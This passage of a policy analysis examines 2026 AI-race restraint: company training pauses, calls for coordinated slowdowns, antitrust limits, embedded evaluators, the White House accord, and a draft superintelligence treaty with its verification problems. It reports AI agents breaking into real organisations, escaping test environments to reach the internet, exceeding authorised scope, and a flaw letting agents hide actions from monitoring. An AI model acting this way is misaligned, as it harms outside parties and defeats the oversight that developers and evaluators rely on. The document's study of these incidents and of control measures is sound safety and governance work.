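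The new promise is weakest when the race is closest, which is when many race models predict the most danger. Only one company can have a significant lead over the others at a time, so the clause would bind at most one developer even if all of them adopted it. In October 2026 Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index. On that measure, Anthropic could reasonably say the clause did not require it to wait. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

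A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops while level with its rivals may only let a less careful one get ahead. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for this problem. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Such a law would also have bound their rivals.

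### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed security failures in a company's own systems. The main cases were:

| Company | What it stopped | Apparent reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The breach of Hugging Face | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
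| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Open-ended when reported on 28 September |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

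The table leaves out delays that the US government imposed, because obeying an order does not count as restraint here. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities.

Before ending its September training pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

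OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

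During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google). Both companies had almost certainly trained these models before the pause, so the launches are not evidence of how they responded to it. Companies do not publish their training schedules, so a rival could have slowed down or sped up without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's own pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's in August, but each company was dealing with its own incidents.

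### Whether this restraint would survive competition

A pause is weak evidence of a company's intentions if the company would have paused anyway. An agent that escapes from a test can damage its developer as well as strangers, so even a company with no interest in slowing the race would stop to repair its test environment. The pauses also sacrificed little, since eleven days is about 5 per cent of a seven-month lead. A stop of that length is hardly a costly signal, which is an act that shows intent because a party with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

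OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. The company gave up a planned release because of its own test results while its main rivals were launching new models. But ordinary commercial caution could also explain the decision, since OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and a legal risk.

An earlier dispute over military use shows more directly what happens when one company refuses and another does not. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, Axios reports. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement leaves broad room for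 surveillance. Anthropic kept to its position despite these consequences, but the military still got a frontier model. The refusal also helped Anthropic commercially, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

The 2026 pauses therefore look mainly like responses to companies' own incidents. In none of these cases did a company with no recent security failure slow down while a rival was catching up, which would have been a stronger test of restraint.

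### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the companies say they want a slowdown but cannot start one alone. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In late July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. The number soon passed 1,200.

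The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the request as one to prepare for later coordination. That limited aim probably made it easier for so many employees of rival companies to sign, and OpenAI helped to shape the wording.

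The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration in AI development to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

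On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown in so many words. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents acting far beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents of that kind could cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An extra year or two spent on alignment, he believed, could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

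1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

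Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because it could not take the other two steps without its rivals or governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). His reply did not commit OpenAI to any limit on its speed of development.

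Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also said that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow down and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding a model would make it harder for criminals to misuse. It would not address either of Amodei's concerns, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

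In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Unlike Anthropic's own promises, a law could bind companies that would rather not slow down.

### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration objects to a slowdown mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

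The size of the American lead gives this objection some force. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than the lead of seven to nine months, so the United States and its allies could not take that long and stay ahead unless something slowed China as well. Chinese developers partly learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat without an agreement, but nobody knows by how much. The objection is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks.

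Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China pull ahead. He supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). These measures would protect the lead over China that makes a slowdown possible, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

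Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry did not have to slow down as a whole, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If companies hold back models of doubtful safety on their own, an industry-wide slowdown would needlessly delay safe models too. But voluntary restraint works only if each company notices the danger and would bear enough of the harm to care, and models of AI races suggest that these conditions often will not hold.

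Other critics question the companies' motives. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reports. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out. He called such rules a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

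### What antitrust law allows

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat the most obviously harmful agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so a good purpose is no defence. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

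Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that if either company's model failed a test for staying under control, both would stop developing similar models until they had a remedy. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks such a pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Act.

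An agreement between AI companies to pause development could violate the Sherman Act even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Encouragement from the White House would not settle the matter either, because the court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials does not exempt an agreement from the Act. A company that pauses by itself is much safer legally, since it has made no agreement with a competitor.

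Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk than a joint pause:

| Cooperation | Legal position, as Felstead describes it |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about cyber threats | Exempt from antitrust law under a 2015 act, if done for cybersecurity |
| Joint safety research and exchange of findings | May qualify as a joint venture, which courts judge under the rule of reason |
| Joint tests that require access to unreleased models | More uncertain |
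| A joint pause | Could count as a restriction of output |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. Companies can also cooperate through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information, but few details of how it works are public (Felstead 2025).

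The most direct remedy Felstead proposes is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from per se illegality and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could allow those that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they are transparent, temporary and open to review. A narrow version would apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability. Felstead also proposes extending the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats to cover information about the risks of frontier models.

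The Justice Department and the FTC could act sooner by reissuing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, this time with explicit protection for safety research. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular proposal before they carry it out, which is slower but gives a more specific answer.

Of these proposals, only the amendment on restricting output would clearly protect a joint pause. Guidelines can reassure companies about how regulators will act, but they don't bind courts or private plaintiffs. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, which suggests that he might accept new ones. But he distrusts safety rules that could protect the largest companies, and the FTC is investigating several leading AI developers. A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies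 would not need to make an agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems. They could make a joint slowdown easier to trust, because companies would not have to rely on each other's executives for evidence of what the others were doing. They can also see problems that testing a finished model misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

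The negotiations were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

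OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff think talking to them is dangerous.

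On 15 October Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic, from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and for Apollo at OpenAI, from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ considerably:

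| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Restrictions on talking to staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
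| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

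Anthropic's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessing organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks the investigations are valuable and the assessors credible,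 but he sees the programme as a retreat from the pledge.

The assignments at OpenAI are still substantial. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The tasks cover model behaviour and how well the safeguards work, but not the speed of development, since there is no agreed speed for the firms to check.

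Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who depend on a company for access still have a reason not to offend it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

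### The White House accord in practice

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies some of the same ideas more widely. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. The single-page document commits the companies to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company must monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then examines both, and an independent board committee reviews the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

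The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said after the first meeting that the force had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

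Specific dates came only on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced these deadlines:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
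| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators, and both linked the step to the accord. The other signatories still had most of the work ahead of them. The announced deadlines are for setting up the controls, not for publishing auditors' findings, so the companies could meet every deadline without the public learning whether the controls work. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

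## Restraint between states: limits, verification and credible promises

A government can hold back every AI developer in its territory, but it has little reason to do so for long unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Governments can hide projects more easily than companies can, because they have secrecy laws and guarded military sites. States can agree to limit what anyone develops, or promise not to use a capability against each other once they have it.

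### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four MIRI researchers drafted an international treaty of 15 articles that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

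The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anyone may train a new model with up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ a developer needs approval, and above 10²⁴ the treaty prohibits training. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³, because people have already downloaded many powerful models and no treaty could recall them. Some invented training runs show how the rules would apply:

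| Training run | FLOP | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains a small language model | 5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| A company trains a new general-purpose model | 3 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| A company retrains a model that existed before the treaty | 3 × 10²³ | Prohibited |
| A company retrains the same model with a tenth of the compute | 3 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| A company trains a new general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
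| Hospitals train a specialised medical model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

To get approval, a company would show the technical body all its code and training data and estimate the compute it needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the company used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to sign before training began. The technical body could then request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might split one large run into several small ones.

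The upper limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, would have exceeded it three times over. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without approval.

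The treaty would therefore also restrict research. It would ban or monitor work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

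Chips are easier to control. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but outsiders could not buy from members, which would give states a reason to join.

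### Violations and who judges them

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A government that suspected a violation would ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against another state, even one that had not joined the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and members would agree in advance not to treat them as aggression. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

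These rules would work better against small states than against the two largest AI powers. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself and veto any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still attack the suspected site, but no clause could guarantee that China, a nuclear power, would accept the attack as law enforcement.

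Scher and colleagues sketch six stages through which such a treaty might come about:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
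4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it carefully.

By late 2026, the two governments had agreed in principle on an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage. They had not announced the promise on cyberattacks or any exchange of data on chips.

The case for the treaty depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or expects researchers to solve the safety problem quickly, would find a decades-long halt excessive. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows whether it would be enough. They also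 admit that the treaty lacks political support, though they mention in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

The draft controls training much more tightly than inference (running a finished model) because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Events have weakened that assumption. A year later, Amodei cited the growing role of AI systems in building their successors as a reason to slow down. If he is right, a state could obey every training limit while using its existing models to help design better ones. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people use models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and perhaps impossible.

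### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An H100 draws about 700 watts. If the chips run at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, as the MIRI researchers assume, a hidden cluster would reach the prohibited level in these times:

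| Hidden H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours |

A thousand hidden chips, costing about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break the limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might not find them. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger, so the checks would work much better against a secret attempt to overtake the frontier than against a small breach of the limit. Retraining an existing model is even easier to hide, because 16 chips, which the owner would not have to declare, could pass the 10²³ ceiling in about ten weeks.

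No single method covers every kind of cheating:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who bought which chips | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories | Sellers have records, but no international register exists |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large sites | Small clusters, or a data centre disguised as another power-hungry plant | In use |
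| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips | Undeclared sites and, without further tests, what the chips are doing | Possible now if the host country agrees |
| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | Disguised work, or new training methods that need less communication | Early development |
| Monitoring built into chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Older chips and chips that the owner has altered | Secure versions probably years away |
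| Repeating declared work | Whether the declared job matches the one that ran | Jobs that nobody declared | Early development |
| Intelligence, interviews and informants | Secret projects | Small, loyal teams | In use |

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest wrote that the technology for checking claims about AI systems was still at an early stage. A 2024 estimate put secure on-chip monitoring two to five years away, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress a year later. Until such monitoring is ready, they think, inspectors would have to stay at data centres continuously or make sure the chips were switched off.

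Network limits are a promising interim measure. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that run a finished one. If inspectors allowed only slow cables between groups of chips, a data centre could still run models for users but could not train a large one. A training method that needed less communication would defeat this check, which is one reason the draft bans research into such methods.

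### What inspection gives away

A state may be unwilling to host even a reliable inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to confirm that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. Often no level of access meets both conditions. They find evidence of this trade-off in interwar rivalries, the Cold War and Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fear of spying proved justified. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, American officials told the *New York Times* that US spies had worked under cover of the UN's inspection teams.

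Better verification technology can make an agreement possible even if neither side trusts the other any more than before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement would bring a state 10 units of benefit, but deters cheating only if inspectors can see 60 per cent of the state's sites. If each percentage point of access reduces the state's security by 0.2 units, the total loss is 12 units and the state refuses. With a better instrument that detects cheating equally well from 30 per cent of sites, the loss would be 6 units and the state would accept.

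The severity of this trade-off for AI depends on what inspectors need to see. Counting chips reveals little about how a country builds its models, but it does reveal where the data centres are. The MIRI researchers say that concentrating chips would make them easier to disable if a state broke the treaty. A chip register could therefore also serve as a list of targets, although satellites can already find the largest sites. Measurements of power and network traffic show roughly how heavily a data centre is being used, but not the design of its models. Idle chips are the easiest to check because they aren't running anything secret.

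The serious difficulty is with runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because inspectors from the rival power would read the code and examine the data. The draft forbids them to take files away, but an expert could still remember a clever method. American companies would have the most to lose, since they are ahead. A treaty that only capped the size of training runs would therefore be easier to accept than one that also policed their methods.

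Military data centres are even harder to verify. The draft allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there. This protects secrets, but it gives a cheating government an obvious place to hide a project.

### What earlier limits show

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and it did so without inspectors. The governments declared their ships and scrapped dozens of them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, so a navy could hardly hide an extra one, and the five powers largely kept to the agreed numbers until the treaty expired.

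The countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty were less honest about what outsiders could not easily see. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked for repairs at Gibraltar, where the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Competition also moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. An AI treaty could face similar problems. Governments could count large data centres much as navies counted battleships, but developers would compete harder on algorithms, which are much harder to observe.

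The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 had good detection but no binding commitment. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Instruments could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but not preparations for them. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and over the next few months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States was less prepared and did not start a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

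A pause in AI training would carry the same risk, because the chips would still exist. A government could prepare its code and data during the pause and start a large run the day it ended. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft would not help against a state that ignored it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

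The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has almost no verification. It took effect in 1975 without giving anyone a right to inspect laboratories, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the true size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The MIRI draft would protect such informants from retaliation and offer them asylum. Their warnings could still come too late, because Pasechnik defected 14 years after the ban took effect and a secret AI project might take only months.

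These cases suggest that checks can expose cheating but cannot make a state stay in an agreement. The cases probably also make verification look more effective than it is, because states tend to accept limits that they already know how to check. For example, the 1963 treaty that followed the moratorium left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

### Promising not to use an advantage

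States that will not limit AI development might still be able to reassure each other about how they will use AI. Patell, of the research group GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The restraint they describe applies only to use, so the United States could keep all its chips and train any model it liked.

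Their aim is to prevent a preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be helpless later. A rival might fear that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt whether AI could ever provide this, but the fear alone could be enough to cause a war. They compare four kinds of costly signal:

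| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state pays nothing | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Money spent on research to make AI models follow the pledge |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | The state gets its payment back | Assets that a third country holds |

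Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain 100 by using its advantage against China. If it lost 20 by breaking a public pledge not to, it would still come out 80 ahead, so it would keep its word only if it stood to lose at least 100. A sunk cost of 20 has no effect on this choice, because the money is gone either way and using the advantage would still leave the government 100 better off. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. But if another country holds 100 in American assets and returns them only if the government keeps its promise, breaking the promise gains it nothing.

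In most versions of Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government copies whatever signal a peaceful one would send, because otherwise its rival would attack early. The rival therefore learns little about the government's intentions from a signal. The signal works only if it makes it unattractive for the government to break its promise later.

Two problems make it difficult for the United States to promise restraint credibly. In the power-shift problem, consequences of breaking a promise that seem serious today may be trivial once AI has made the United States much richer and stronger. A country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may also care less about its reputation. In the type-shift problem, the government's intentions change. Voters may replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

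Patell and Guest suggest putting AI chips in escrow, where a third party holds them as security. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely because they would stay useful. However, it might be strong enough to take them back by force.

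A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making the feared attack impossible. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lacked the ability to design devastating new weapons, or that always refused to do so. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a harmless-looking model could still help invent a technology with military uses or build a successor without the same safeguards. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret models. That could require tracking much of the country's computing power, so a promise about use would need some of the same checks as a limit on development.

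Other steps are possible sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could gain more control over first strikes and covert operations. Each of these steps is a weak signal of restraint, and some signals could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready.

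Even weak signals of restraint can help if the rival is uncertain. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it against China. The overall chance of dominance being used against China in this way is 12.5 per cent. If Beijing would go to war at anything above 10 per cent, a signal that lowered only the last estimate to 30 per cent would bring the total to 7.5 per cent and prevent the war.

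### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base restraint on threats instead of promises. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position.

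Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development requires no treaty, and the major powers already have cyber forces and missiles. But each side must be able to tell when the other is getting dangerously close, and progress in algorithms leaves few outward signs. Without an agreed threshold, a state also has to guess which training run would provoke an attack. The MIRI draft keeps the threat of sabotage but ties it to published limits and inspections, so states would at least know what is prohibited.

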